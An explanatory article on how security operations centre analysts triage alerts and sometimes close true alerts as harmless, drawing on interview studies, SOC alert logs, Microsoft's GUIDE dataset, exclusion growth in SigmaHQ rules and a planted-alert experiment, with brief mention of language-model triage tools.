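# Human SOC analysts closing true alerts on plausible innocent readings, and whether language models do the same

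## How security alerts are closed and why most closures are right

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for intruders. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) describes it as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Much of its daily work is handling alerts, which are automatic notices that activity on a laptop, server or user account fits a pattern that attackers also produce. Analysts close almost all alerts as harmless, and they are nearly always right. Occasionally, an analyst closes a true alert, one set off by an attacker, after accepting an innocent explanation such as scheduled maintenance or a badly written rule. This error is a false closure. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, now do some of this sorting too and can make the same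 mistake.

### From rule to verdict

Computers log which programs start, who signs in and which machines connect to each other. A SIEM (security information and event management system) gathers these logs in one searchable place. Detection rules then search these logs and raise alerts. One example is Elastic's *PsExec Network Connection* rule, which is published with its query and advice for the analyst. PsExec is a Microsoft tool for running commands on another Windows machine. Administrators use it all the time, and so do attackers who have broken into one machine and want to reach the next. The rule runs every five minutes and raises a low-severity alert when PsExec starts with a setting that skips the licence dialog and the same process then opens a network connection. Skipping the dialog is a hint that the tool may be new to that machine.

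The alert then joins a queue. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) reports that about 500 alerts a day usually need human judgement at Expel, a company that monitors other firms' systems. On 5 May 2021, its analysts triaged 672 alerts, performed 67 investigations and handled one security incident. Expel's *Performance metrics, part 3* gives a typical triage time of four minutes, so 500 alerts take about 33 hours of work.

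A tier-1 analyst usually does triage, the first look at an alert. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, describe these analysts as typically junior and say they decide only whether an alert is "interesting", in which case it goes to a more senior analyst. They check whether the alert is relevant to the systems they monitor, what other alerts surround it, how the affected machine has been behaving, and whether the supposed attack shows any sign of having worked. Beyond that there is little agreed procedure, and two analysts may handle the same alert quite differently. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), tier 2 investigates incidents, while tier 3 does forensics and hunts for threats that no rule has caught.

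For the PsExec alert, Elastic suggests six checks: whether company policy allows the tool, what program launched it, what other alerts the user or machine raised in the past 48 hours, whether the account should be doing this, what the target machine is for, and which commands ran. The analyst can dismiss the alert if policy allows the tool and they found nothing suspicious about the user or the machines. An analyst can truthfully say they found nothing suspicious whether they made all six checks or only one.

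Deciding how much checking is enough is the hard part of the job. *HESP* (2026), a paper on triage by language models, gives the example of a sudden spike in failed logins and web errors. It looks like someone trying out stolen passwords, but it could also come from a different attack, an authorised vulnerability scan, a routine health check that a rule wrongly flagged as an attack, or an administration page left open to the internet. Looking up the source address in a database of known threats may return "malicious", which fits three of these explanations. Reading the page's configuration would confirm or rule out the last one with little effort, but an investigator will only do this if they still have that explanation in mind.

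When an analyst escalates an alert, a colleague looks at it again, but usually nobody rechecks an alert that the analyst closes. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that because a closed alert may get no further review, a mistaken closure lets the attack proceed, while a mistaken escalation uses up analysts' attention. A tier-1 analyst who escalated everything would overwhelm tier 2. But the next analyst discovers a needless escalation in the ordinary course of work, whereas a mistaken closure usually has no second reviewer to catch it.

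Some SOCs re-check a sample of closed work. Peters and Hencinski say Expel inspects 20 of its roughly 500 daily alerts. PwC, in an announcement for a product that reviews every ticket, puts the usual sample at about 10%. SpecterOps' *Introducing the Funnel of Fidelity* (2019), which draws on the security firm's consulting work, reports that organisations very commonly leave triage to tier 1 with no checks and balances.

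### What the closing label means

In Microsoft Sentinel, a widely used SIEM, analysts must give a reason before closing an incident (Sentinel's unit of work, made up of one or more alerts). The five choices are true positive, "Benign Positive – suspicious but expected", false positive due to flawed rule logic, false positive due to bad data, and "Undetermined", for cases the analyst can't settle. Microsoft introduced this list and made the choice mandatory so that customers could tune their rules and measure their SOC's performance (Munoz, 2020, *What's New*). Before then, analysts could choose only between true positive and false positive, and could close an incident without choosing either.

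An analyst who labels an alert a "true positive" has judged that the rule worked and the threat was real. "False positive" means that the analyst blames the rule or its data. Expel, which has its own set of closing reasons, gives the example of a login flagged as coming from outside the United States when the address is in Kentucky. "Benign positive" means that the rule matched what its author wrote it to match, but the analyst decided that the activity was legitimate. Microsoft's *View and Manage security alerts* calls this a "benign true positive" and gives as examples a penetration test (an attack that the organisation itself commissioned) and the known behaviour of an approved application.

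An analyst can identify a false positive by checking the rule against the logs, but calling an alert a benign true positive means judging what someone was trying to do, which the rule can't detect. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 SOC practitioners for *99% False Positives*, and one, an incident responder, called such alerts "benign triggers". The condition is "perfectly matched", he or she said, but "the circumstances are completely legitimate", and the activity "just manifests in the same way as particular malware would". For example, a PsExec log entry can look identical whether the command was run by an administrator or by an attacker using the administrator's stolen password.

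The information that separates the two cases is mostly outside the logs, in a change ticket, a phone call, or someone's knowledge of who works on which server. A Microsoft employee, answering Klongkaew (2023) in *I would like an explanation on Sentinel's case closure*, gave the example of someone who raises their own access rights to deploy a legitimate change. The SOC would normally want to know about that, but in this case it is harmless. Often nobody has told the SOC about the change. One analyst in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues described a flood of unusual network traffic that the networking team, sitting next to the SOC, could not explain. The cause was a new security tool that somebody had deployed without mentioning it. After a few episodes like that, an analyst could quite reasonably expect the next oddity to have an undocumented innocent explanation too.

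The label applies to only one occurrence of the activity. Microsoft's guidance for Defender XDR, a related product, includes the category "Informational, expected activity" for alerts that are technically accurate but reflect normal behaviour or a test. According to the guidance, analysts will generally want to ignore these alerts but should expect to see them again when real attackers cause the same activity. By contrast, they generally don't want to see a false positive again. So an analyst who files a benign true positive under "false positive" also gives the wrong signal about whether the rule is worth keeping.

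Expel also has a closing reason that Sentinel lacks, "Attack failed", for attempts that compromised nothing. Scanning of public websites is a common example, and Expel considers some of it normal enough to need no follow-up. The alert is still true in these cases. Whether closing it counts as an error depends on whether the analyst recognised the attack and judged that it had failed, or mistook it for innocent activity. Counts of "missed attacks" can vary considerably depending on how a study treats these cases.

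Language models use the same terms. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage system of several cooperating models, with four categories for alerts that need no action: benign positive, false positive through faulty logic, false positive through faulty data, and undetermined. A model that labels an alert benign positive is making the same judgement about purpose as the human analyst.

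### Ten thousand alerts

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, and attackers set off 10 of them. The analyst escalates 8 of those 10, along with 5% of the harmless ones. Rounded to whole alerts, the outcome looks like this:

| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless alerts | 500 | 9,490 | 9,990 |
| Total | 508 | 9,492 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,492 closures, 9,490 were correct, which is 99.98%. Yet the analyst closed one true alert in five.

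Three separate measures describe these results. Sensitivity is the share of true alerts that the analyst escalates, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-closure rate is the share of true alerts that the analyst closes as harmless, here 2 of 10, or 20%. These two add up to 100% if every true alert is either escalated or closed as harmless. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are true, here 8 of 508, or about 1.6%.

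The share of closures that are correct is almost useless as a measure of how careful an analyst is. An analyst who closed all 10,000 alerts without reading them would be right 99.9% of the time, because only ten are true. Catching eight of those ten would raise the share by only 0.08 percentage points. Even if one alert in a hundred were true, as an analyst's estimate of 99% false positives implies, an analyst who caught eight in ten true alerts would wrongly close a fifth of them and still have closures that were 99.8% correct.

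In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated how the rarity of intrusions affects a detector's accuracy. The example is a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 are hostile. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would still be false. At one false alarm per thousand harmless records, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson also found that the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, however poor the detector, because nearly everything is harmless, and called this "the base-rate fallacy in reverse". An analyst who closes an alert is likewise judging that there is nothing to worry about, and the rarity of intrusions makes that judgement look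 accurate in the same way.

This makes it hard for analysts to learn from experience. At 500 alerts a day, a whole team takes twenty days to work through the 10,000 alerts in the example, and it may get no sign of the two false closures when they happen. If reviewers draw 20 of every 500 alerts at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the two is only about 8%. With a 10% sample it is 19%, and the reviewer would still have to notice what the first analyst missed. Needless escalations are much easier to see, since tier 2 opens more than sixty harmless alerts for each true one. Complaints about them will tend to push analysts towards closing more alerts.

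### Four ways to miss an attack

After a breach, people often say that the SOC "missed" the alert. That can describe four events with different causes and remedies.

Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. This happens because there are too few analysts, and no one has judged these alerts, rightly or wrongly.

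Sometimes an analyst opened the alert and closed it after reading the activity as innocent, which is a false closure in the strict sense. SpecterOps describes exercises in which its staff played the attacker and used Kerberoasting, a way to get at passwords by requesting service tickets from a Windows network. The client's rule for detecting this technique raised an alert, but the analyst didn't know enough about Kerberoasting to tell a hostile ticket request from an ordinary one, and marked the alert as a false positive.

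In a third kind of case, the analyst escalated the alert but nobody acted on it, so the failure came after triage. This happened at the retailer Target in 2013.

Sometimes no alert appears because the rule has an exclusion, a clause that stops it from firing in a stated circumstance. Elastic's PsExec rule has several. It ignores copies of PsExec in certain folders belonging to a program called Docusnap, and anything that the Cynet security scanner launches. These exclusions are sensible, but they also mean that an attacker who ran PsExec from one of the Docusnap folders would not trigger this rule.

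SOCs also add their own exclusions, often straight after closing an alert. Microsoft describes two ways to do this in Sentinel. An analyst can create an automation rule that closes matching incidents on arrival and records the reason. The rule expires after 24 hours by default. Alternatively, an engineer can edit the detection query, and that exclusion lasts until someone changes it back. Microsoft argues for temporary exclusions because maintenance work may trigger false positives that would be true incidents at any other time.

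Exclusions can also make the figures look better. If the SOC in the example excludes a noisy alert type that produces 1,000 of its 10,000 alerts, including one of the two true alerts the analyst closed, nine true alerts remain. The analyst still escalates eight, so the false-closure rate falls from 20% to 11% even though the SOC detects the same number of attacks as before.

### Seven patterns behind false closures

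The same few patterns recur in the evidence on people and on language models. Most are shortcuts that give the right answer nearly every time, for the reason the arithmetic above shows.

- Learned dismissal is closing a type of alert with little checking because earlier alerts of that type were harmless; Axelsson expected a low share of real intrusions to "teach" operators to ignore every alarm.
- Stopping at the first innocent explanation means accepting a reading that fits, such as an authorised scan, without running the query that could tell it from an attack.
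- Treating an empty search as clearance means taking a log query that returned no records as evidence of harmlessness, when it shows only that this query found nothing.
- Assuming that a security tool already dealt with the matter is easy when the software implies as much, as with the incidents that Mariano (2024), in *Incidents in Microsoft Sentinel Auto-Closing Without Automation Rules*, found closing themselves as benign and "Resolved at source".
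- Deferring to an earlier verdict means letting a colleague's or a machine's past closure stand in for a fresh look, and Saban (2022), in *Reduce time to response with classification*, presents the display of past verdicts in Microsoft's software as a way to triage "with more confidence".
- Attention decline is the loss of vigilance over a long run of alerts, so that an analyst overlooks late in a shift what would have stood out at the start.
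- Turning a closure into a permanent exclusion extends a judgement about one alert to every later alert that matches it, including any that an attacker sets off.

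## What analysts report and what SOC records show

Researchers can investigate whether analysts work like this by asking them or by studying their alert logs, closing labels and edited rules. Both methods explain fairly well why so many alerts are harmless, but neither yields a false-closure rate, because an analyst who closes a true alert doesn't realize it is true and gives it the same label as the harmless ones.

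### Where "99% false positives" comes from

The best-known figure on the subject comes from the title of an interview study by Alahmadi and colleagues, "99% False Positives: A Qualitative Study of SOC Analysts' Perspectives on Security Alarms". They first surveyed 20 SOC practitioners online, then interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, five of which sell monitoring to other organisations. Most interviews took about an hour at the participant's workplace. Two researchers coded the first five transcripts against a list of themes, adding new ones as needed, and the lead researcher coded the rest. Very little new came up after the thirteenth interview.

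The 99% figure comes from one lead analyst at a British security company, who told interviewers, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and added that the team still has to look at them. Survey respondents' figures varied. One said that 1 in every 100 alerts investigated was an actual threat, while another said 50 in 200.

Interviewees also meant different things by "false positive". Some reserved the term "false alarm" for an alert with no security event behind it. For example, one manager had a customer who sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command for deleting data, and the detection rule matched the words regardless of context, so every sale set off an alert for SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into a website's input. The same manager's tools also raised many alerts about outdated versions of Java,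 but these were accurate, because the companies kept using the old, vulnerable versions. Interviewees called alerts like these "benign triggers", meaning benign true positives.

Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consists mostly of benign triggers. That is plausible, but the study offers little evidence for it. One analyst gave the 99% figure, and an incident responder at a different SOC, in Bulgaria, said that benign triggers were the usual case. The study did not check either statement against alert logs.

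The interviews are more useful on how analysts arrive at an innocent reading. One team spent some time investigating a large flow of data from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had recently bought that company. An analyst who was once surprised to see no traffic from a customer on Fridays now looks up where customers are and what hours they work. None of this information was in the logs, and sometimes analysts can't get it. SOCs with government customers may not be allowed to see classified network diagrams, and outsourced SOCs see only the logs that a customer agrees to share.

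Vague alerts make this worse. A lead analyst said that without the content that triggered a rule, "you can't really confirm whether something bad has happened or not". Alahmadi and colleagues report that analysts in that position tend to take no action, which is about as close as the interviews come to describing a false closure.

Some pressures push analysts to raise alerts rather than close them. An engineer at another security company said most analysts are afraid not to raise alarms with the customer, so they raise quite a lot of them to be safe. The customer then has to judge the alert, and may call it a false positive simply because they already knew about the activity.

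Two answers in the survey show the limits of what respondents can report. Fourteen of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently raise alerts when nothing has happened, and only two disagreed. Five agreed that their tools frequently miss real events, six disagreed and nine chose the neutral option. People have much less evidence about missed attacks than about false alarms. None of the survey's ten statements asked about respondents' own mistaken closures, which they would have had the same trouble estimating.

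### Metrics, missing context and burnout

In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed eight analysts and ten managers about topics including how their organisations measure a SOC's performance. The managers relied mainly on counts and times, such as tickets per analyst, average time to close an incident and the number of incidents still open. The only quality measures anyone mentioned were the severity of incidents and of vulnerabilities. Nobody described a measure of whether closures were correct. An analyst who wrongly closes a true alert in four minutes does better on tickets per analyst and closing time than one who spends an hour on it and then escalates it.

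Half the analysts who discussed metrics called them inefficient, compared with 10% of the managers. With so few interviewees, that is at most four analysts and one manager. One analyst said that counting events was "a way to make it seem like your SOC is improving". The study shows that the incentive exists and that managers seem less worried about it than the analysts it affects, but it doesn't show that any of these measures led anyone to close an alert they should have escalated.

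Fifteen of the 18 interviewees also said that false positives were not a major problem, which seems to contradict the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. Another part may be that everyone Kokulu and colleagues interviewed tunes their systems by correcting or suppressing alerts that prove false, which leaves fewer false positives to deal with. But one manager warned that eliminating every false positive would mean missing some real attacks.

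The most common complaint was that SOC staff could not see the whole network. About 71% of analysts and 60% of managers raised it. One manager of an outsourced SOC had received alerts from devices the SOC had never agreed to monitor. An analyst who doesn't know what a machine is for can still think of an innocent reason for its behavior, but can't check whether it is true.

Sundaramurthy and colleagues instead did anthropological fieldwork inside SOCs. *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers* (2014), an early paper from the project, describes work at two companies and a university and explains that SOC staff pass on what they know to one another without writing it down. Interviewers can miss such knowledge because people don't always think to mention it.

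The fieldwork led to *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015), which links burnout to four conditions: skills, empowerment, creativity and growth. In a summary of the model, Microsoft describes burnout as a vicious cycle. Analysts need creativity to handle new problems and those the SOC's written procedures don't cover, but creativity suffers when the work never varies. Growth depends closely on creativity, so analysts who do the same thing all day also learn less. The project's poster, *Bringing Anthropology into Cybersecurity*, attributes burnout to poor management of people.

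This model of burnout offers a possible reason why a tired analyst might accept the first innocent explanation that fits. Looking for a second is the kind of work the model associates with creativity. But the model gives no estimate of how many true alerts burnt-out analysts close.

A more recent study casts doubt on whether analysts can reliably explain their own reasoning. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) combined questionnaires with a practical test of 12 full-time analysts at one European SOC. The analysts worked through six cases built from real alerts in their own SOC, with over 30,000 logged events in total. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

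Participants' verdicts were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. In one case, a scheduled vulnerability scan had set off 15 alerts, and the deciding evidence was an asset database entry that identified the source as a scanning server. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly. Some participants said information was missing, although they had all the tools they needed.

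Twelve people in one SOC can't represent the profession, and guessing between "true" and "false" is right half the time. The gap still matters for closures, because an analyst who dismisses a harmless alert for a mistaken reason gets the right result and may then apply the same reason to an alert that an attacker set off.

### Fourteen million alerts at a research centre

Alert logs don't depend on analysts' memory, but organisations rarely let researchers see them. Only a few of the 87 core studies in the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* have evidence from production systems or fieldwork.

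Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, obtained the logs of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility at the University of Illinois with a nine-person SOC. Their dataset holds 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitor raised between April 2018 and July 2022. The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards by cause:

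| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attack (the attacker got in or did damage) | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt (hostile but unsuccessful) | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unexplained | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The researchers worked out these labels afterwards instead of using the verdicts analysts gave at the time. To find true attacks, they took the SOC's reports on investigated break-ins and looked for alerts from the same day involving the same network addresses. They counted alerts as attack attempts if an automatic blocking system had acted on them, excluding those that turned out to be benign.

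Benign triggers took the most work to identify. The researchers reviewed every alert category with two of the SOC's analysts and listed known scanners, outside security testers and old systems. When the lists weren't enough, they asked users or administrators what a machine was doing. They counted an alert as benign only if the evidence was clear, so the benign share of 48.91% is a minimum. The remaining alerts went into the unexplained quarter.

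The 1,114 alerts that make up the 0.01% come from three attacks, and a single break-in through a badly configured database in November 2021 produced 1,101 of them. The intruder used the captured server to scan and attack other machines, which repeatedly set off alerts. The other two attacks produced 13, or about one in every 1.1 million alerts overall. In one of them, somebody used an internal account to mine Bitcoin, which set off a single alert on a day with 24,921. The SOC caught it, but if an analyst had mistakenly closed that alert, no other alert would have pointed to the attack.

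About a month before the database break-in, the intruder used the same address to scan at least 175 of the centre's machines, including the one they later took over, and set off five alerts over five days. Yang and colleagues suggest that these signals were too weak to attract attention. Most of the 3.9 million attack attempts were also scans, and treating a scan as background noise was nearly always right.

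About 2.7 million of the benign alerts in the table came from outside firms working with the centre on security tests and audits, mostly checks for the widespread Log4j flaw. Another 2.55 million were failures in the monitor's own logging. So more than a third of the benign triggers required no judgement about anyone's intent, and the share of alerts that require an analyst to make the difficult decision between an administrator and an intruder is lower than 48.91%.

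The researchers also found the undocumented innocent activity that interviewees complain about. For no obvious reason, 384 internal addresses had set off scanning alerts. The causes they confirmed included web crawlers, and scanners that other departments or the SOC's own staff had set up without proper documentation. The most persistent "attacker" in the logs, active on 573 days, was an undocumented test scanner belonging to a member of the SOC.

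Yang and colleagues say that the unexplained quarter of alerts may be a mixture of attack attempts, benign triggers, faulty alerts and true attacks that the SOC missed. The daily pattern of these alerts looks more like that of benign triggers than that of attack attempts, so most of them are probably harmless. But attacks are so rare that even a tiny share of these alerts could matter. If one in 100,000 came from an attack that nobody found, that would be 34 alerts, compared with 13 from the two quieter attacks that the SOC knows about. This dataset can't give a false-closure rate because nobody knows how many true alerts there were.

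The SOC recorded eleven successful attacks from 2018 to 2022. The network monitor detected seven, account owners found two, and outside parties or other tools found two. The monitor had raised no relevant alert for the four attacks found by other means, so analysts had nothing to close by mistake.

All of this data comes from one SOC with an unusual network, which researchers anywhere in the world can connect to. The data also excludes alerts from software on individual computers, so the proportions could be quite different at a bank or a hospital.

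### Microsoft's million labelled incidents

In *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Freitas and Gharib (2024) released GUIDE, a Microsoft dataset of a million incidents from 6,100 customer organisations over two weeks. The customers' own analysts had labelled each incident as a true positive, a false positive or a benign positive.

Freitas and Gharib break down a sample of incidents that Microsoft used to train its software. In the region that GUIDE comes from, 52% were benign positives, 34% false positives and 14% true positives. Across twelve regions, the figures were 46%, 35% and 19%. These are not the shares in GUIDE itself or in the full queue. The sample leaves out incidents that no analyst graded, and it keeps at most 1,000 incidents for each combination of detection rules and verdict, so the most common kinds are underrepresented.

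About half of Microsoft's sample is benign, roughly as at the research centre, but the share of true positives is more than a thousand times the 0.01% that Yang and colleagues found. Much of this difference comes from definitions. Yang and colleagues count an attack as true only if it succeeded, whereas an analyst can reasonably label a failed attack a true positive. Counting attack attempts as well as true attacks raises the hostile share at the research centre to 27%. Microsoft's sample also counts incidents rather than alerts, and each incident can include many alerts.

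Freitas and Gharib report that "benign positive" has no standard definition and that analysts apply the label inconsistently, even within a single SOC. They attribute most of their triage software's errors to this. In a test on 9,160 incidents, 81% of the software's errors involved confusing benign positives with one of the other two labels.

They say the software rarely mistakes a true positive for something harmless, and put the figure at 2.4%. That is a share of all the incidents in the test. Analysts had labelled 1,149 of them true positives, and the software called 220 of these (19%) benign or false. The large number of harmless incidents makes the error look small, just as it makes the share of closures that are correct look high.

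Freitas and Gharib describe the analysts' labels as "ground truth", the machine learning term for answers that researchers treat as correct. If an analyst closed a true alert as benign, GUIDE records it as benign. The scoring then rewards software for repeating the mistake and penalizes it for spotting the attack. The 19% therefore measures disagreement with analysts, some of whom may have been wrong, and a model trained on past closures will also learn to repeat any mistakes in them.

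Experts later reviewed part of this data for *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026). They went through the queues of 499 organisations in GUIDE, with fuller context than the public data contains, and picked the 20 incidents in each that most needed attention, producing 9,980 new labels. They were ranking incidents by urgency and did not set out to check the original verdicts. An incident that they placed near the top and an analyst had closed as benign would be a good candidate for a false closure, but the ranking alone would not confirm it.

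### How closures become exclusions

An analyst who closes the same harmless alert every morning will eventually want it to stop. The SOC rarely has the authority to remove the cause. Rewriting the rule more precisely is slow, and sometimes impossible because the log contains nothing that separates the harmless case from the hostile one. Lowering the severity leaves just as many alerts, and deleting the rule means the SOC no longer detects the attack. Adding an exclusion is quick and keeps most of the rule working. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) set out these options and then measured what happens to exclusions over time.

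They studied SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules in the Sigma format, which SOCs can convert for their own SIEM. Version control preserves every edit to the collection, with its date. The researchers wrote a program to compare successive versions of each rule, covering nine years and 8,234 changes to what the rules match. The program counted an edit as a new exclusion if the list of exceptions grew but the rule's coverage did not.

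Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and only 37 ended up wider. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years, using a method that accounts for exclusions still in place when the data end.

One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83% of the exclusions the program had flagged, which would reduce the 1,642 to about 1,360. The program also miscounts some withdrawals, so the ratio is more reliable than either total.

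One exclusion from December 2022 shows how small these edits are. The rule raises an alert when someone deletes or disables important Windows scheduled tasks, including those for System Restore and for Microsoft's Defender antivirus. Attackers have obvious reasons to do this. But Defender also removes and re-creates its own tasks whenever it upgrades, and each upgrade was raising an alert. A maintainer therefore added a filter and changed the last line, which had read simply "condition: selection":

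```
filter:
    SubjectUserName|endswith: '$'
condition: selection and not filter
```

In Windows, an account name that ends in a dollar sign belongs to a machine. The edit stops the upgrade alerts, as intended. It also stops alerts about every other task on the list when a machine account makes the change, so an attacker who controls such an account can switch off System Restore's tasks without triggering this rule. The filter has no expiry date, and the rule doesn't specify when to review it.

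Someone has the job of adding an exclusion when the noise becomes annoying, but Dhananjeyan and Kumaran write that "removing is nobody's". Anyone who wanted to remove an exclusion would need to know why it was there, whether the reason still held and what had come to depend on it. They would also need a reason to look. People usually review a rule because it has raised an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that might have prompted a review. The researchers offer this explanation because it fits their data, but they haven't tested it directly. About three quarters of the withdrawals came within a year, and there were hardly any after two years, which is consistent with it.

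An exclusion may stay broad even when a comment explicitly asks users to narrow it. Another rule detects programs that load a Windows component for making backup copies of disks. Backup software does this, and so does ransomware just before it encrypts a machine. In October 2022 the rule gained an exclusion for everything in the Program Files folders, with a comment asking users to replace it with the exact applications they run. The exclusion was unchanged three and a half years later.

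Maintainers also don't seem to revisit the riskiest exclusions first. Some rules are the only ones in the collection that detect a particular attack technique, so when one of them has an exclusion, no other rule covers the activity it ignores. Exclusions on these rules lasted about as long as the others, although there were only 71 to compare.

A long-lived exclusion may still be correct, because the excluded program may still be harmless. The rule files can't show whether it is, and they don't record the alert closures that led to the edits. The best evidence that closures led to edits is in the maintainers' notes. Words such as "false positive" or "noisy" appear in 31% of the notes on new exclusions that the researchers could match to a single edit, compared with 3% of those on other edits.

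The figures also don't show how long a typical SOC keeps its own exclusions, because SigmaHQ isn't a SOC. Its maintainers respond to complaints from many organisations, while a SOC adjusts rules for one network or a few and can add or remove exclusions without outsiders seeing. The figures do matter to SOCs that use the public rules, since those SOCs take on exclusions for software they may never have installed.

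### The hidden-label problem

Interviews and records are unreliable evidence of false closures in different ways. In an interview, analysts can describe being tired, rushed or short of context, and can recall mistakes that later came to light, but not mistakes they never discovered. They may also keep quiet about mistakes they know of, particularly when senior staff arranged the interview, as they did for Alahmadi and colleagues.

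Records don't depend on memory, but if an analyst mistakes an attack for a harmless alert, they list it as harmless. In the earlier example of a SOC with 10,000 alerts, ten of them true, the analyst escalates eight of the ten. Once tier 2 has sorted out the needless escalations, the records show 8 attacks and 9,992 harmless alerts. A perfect analyst's records would show 10 attacks and 9,990 harmless alerts. The first set of records doesn't show that two labels are wrong, so the SOC just appears to have had fewer attacks.

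More data of the same kind doesn't help. A million labelled incidents give a very precise estimate of how often analysts choose "benign positive", but they can't be used to estimate how often analysts should have chosen something else. That requires information the analyst didn't have or didn't use, which may not stay available. The research centre keeps its detailed connection logs for only two years because of their size.

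The two kinds of evidence do agree on several points. Interviewees say many of their alerts are accurate but harmless, and Yang and colleagues found that at least 49% were. Interviewees complain that colleagues change things without telling the SOC, and the logs contained scanners that nobody had documented. Managers say they tune out noisy alerts, and the Sigma rules grow steadily narrower. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also cite interviews by Vermeer and colleagues with 17 professionals at security service providers, who said they routinely add exclusions and seldom revisit them. This makes it more likely that rules inside SOCs also narrow over time, as those in the public Sigma repository do.

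This agreement between interviews and logs is good evidence of what is in the alert queue, but much weaker evidence that analysts closed the alerts correctly, because the two sources aren't independent on that point. An analyst who mistakes an attack for a routine scan will record it as a scan in the log and describe it as one in an interview.

Yang and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they made fresh checks and asked administrators what machines were doing. But some of their benign labels rest on lists of trusted addresses, so they would have labelled an intruder's activity benign if it came from a hijacked scanner on the list. Researchers can avoid the problem by planting an attack themselves, because they then know the right label before any analyst sees the alert.

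## Experiments on people sorting true alerts from false ones

Kersten and colleagues planted alerts from malware attacks among real alerts at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven and asked ten of its tier-1 analysts to sort the mixture. Analysts working in their usual way dismissed about a third of the attack alerts. Experiments like this are rare. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) includes a design for a 40-person triage study but leaves running it to future work because of limited resources and ethics-review constraints. Most existing experiments used students or other volunteers, who may not behave like analysts.

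### Ten analysts and 22 planted alerts

The Eindhoven SOC watches networks for small and medium-sized organisations in education, IT services and manufacturing. Its tier-1 analysts are interns hired from a university security programme who stay for four to six months. The ten analysts in the experiment had only just joined.

The researchers combined 178 alerts from two and a half weeks of traffic on one customer's network with 22 from the planted attacks. The SOC had been recording that network only for technical tests, so no participant had seen its alerts before. The researchers divided the 200 alerts into ten batches of 20, each containing one attack that had set off between one and four alerts. Every analyst worked through four batches, marked each alert "interesting" (escalate) or "not interesting" (close), and wrote down why.

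Five analysts worked as usual. The other five followed a checking process that one of the SOC's tier-2 analysts had designed and two more experienced experts had tested. It arranges the usual tier-1 checks into 13 steps across four stages (relevance, additional alerts, context and attack evidence). The steps include checking how specific and how old the detection rule is, how often the same alert has come up before and what analysts concluded about it, and whether the attack matters to this customer.

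The process only specifies what analysts should look at first, not which findings justify closing an alert. Analysts in the experiment had to record what they found at each step.

| | Usual way of working | With the process |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts wrongly closed | 15 of 44 (34%) | 5 of 44 (11%) |
| Harmless alerts correctly closed | 53 of 56 (95%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |

Two analysts in each group judged each of the 22 attack alerts, which gives 44 judgements per group. The second row covers 28 harmless alerts because the tier-2 analyst had time to label only 50 of the 200 alerts.

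Researchers could measure the 34% false-closure rate directly. By comparison, *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI systems that investigate incidents, says tier-2 analysts typically detect 85–90% of true alerts. It attributes that range to "SOC operational data", which leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

The analysts' written reasons show how some of the mistakes happened. Those without the process typically closed an alert after a single check. One analyst closed an alert about traffic to a server that controls the BazarBackdoor malware because the exchange contained only ten packets, which was "below 50". The SOC had no such limit for this type of alert. The researchers later learned that analysts used 50 as a cut-off for a different attack, in which someone repeatedly guesses passwords to log in remotely.

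Another case clearly shows learned dismissal. The alert matched a JA3 fingerprint, a code that summarises how a program opens an encrypted connection, and the fingerprint suggested the Dridex malware. Two analysts closed it, having seen many false positives from JA3 alerts. One analyst who followed the process also expected a false positive ("JA3 is never interesting for us") but escalated the alert anyway. Others in that group had noticed a second alert, about a backdoor, involving the same address. The process includes checking how often an alert has turned out to be harmless, which could easily encourage learned dismissal. In this case the next step, looking at surrounding alerts, gave analysts a reason not to rely on that history.

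Ten people is a very small sample, and their results varied a lot. Three of the five analysts without the process made 12 of that group's 15 mistakes. Another missed only one attack alert in nine, as good a result as most of the analysts who had the process. With five different interns, the gap between the groups might have been much smaller, or larger.

The researchers didn't assign the groups at random. The first five recruits got the process and the next five didn't, so the effect of the process can't be separated from any other difference between the two groups. The first group also had in-depth training from a tier-2 analyst, which may have helped as much as the process itself.

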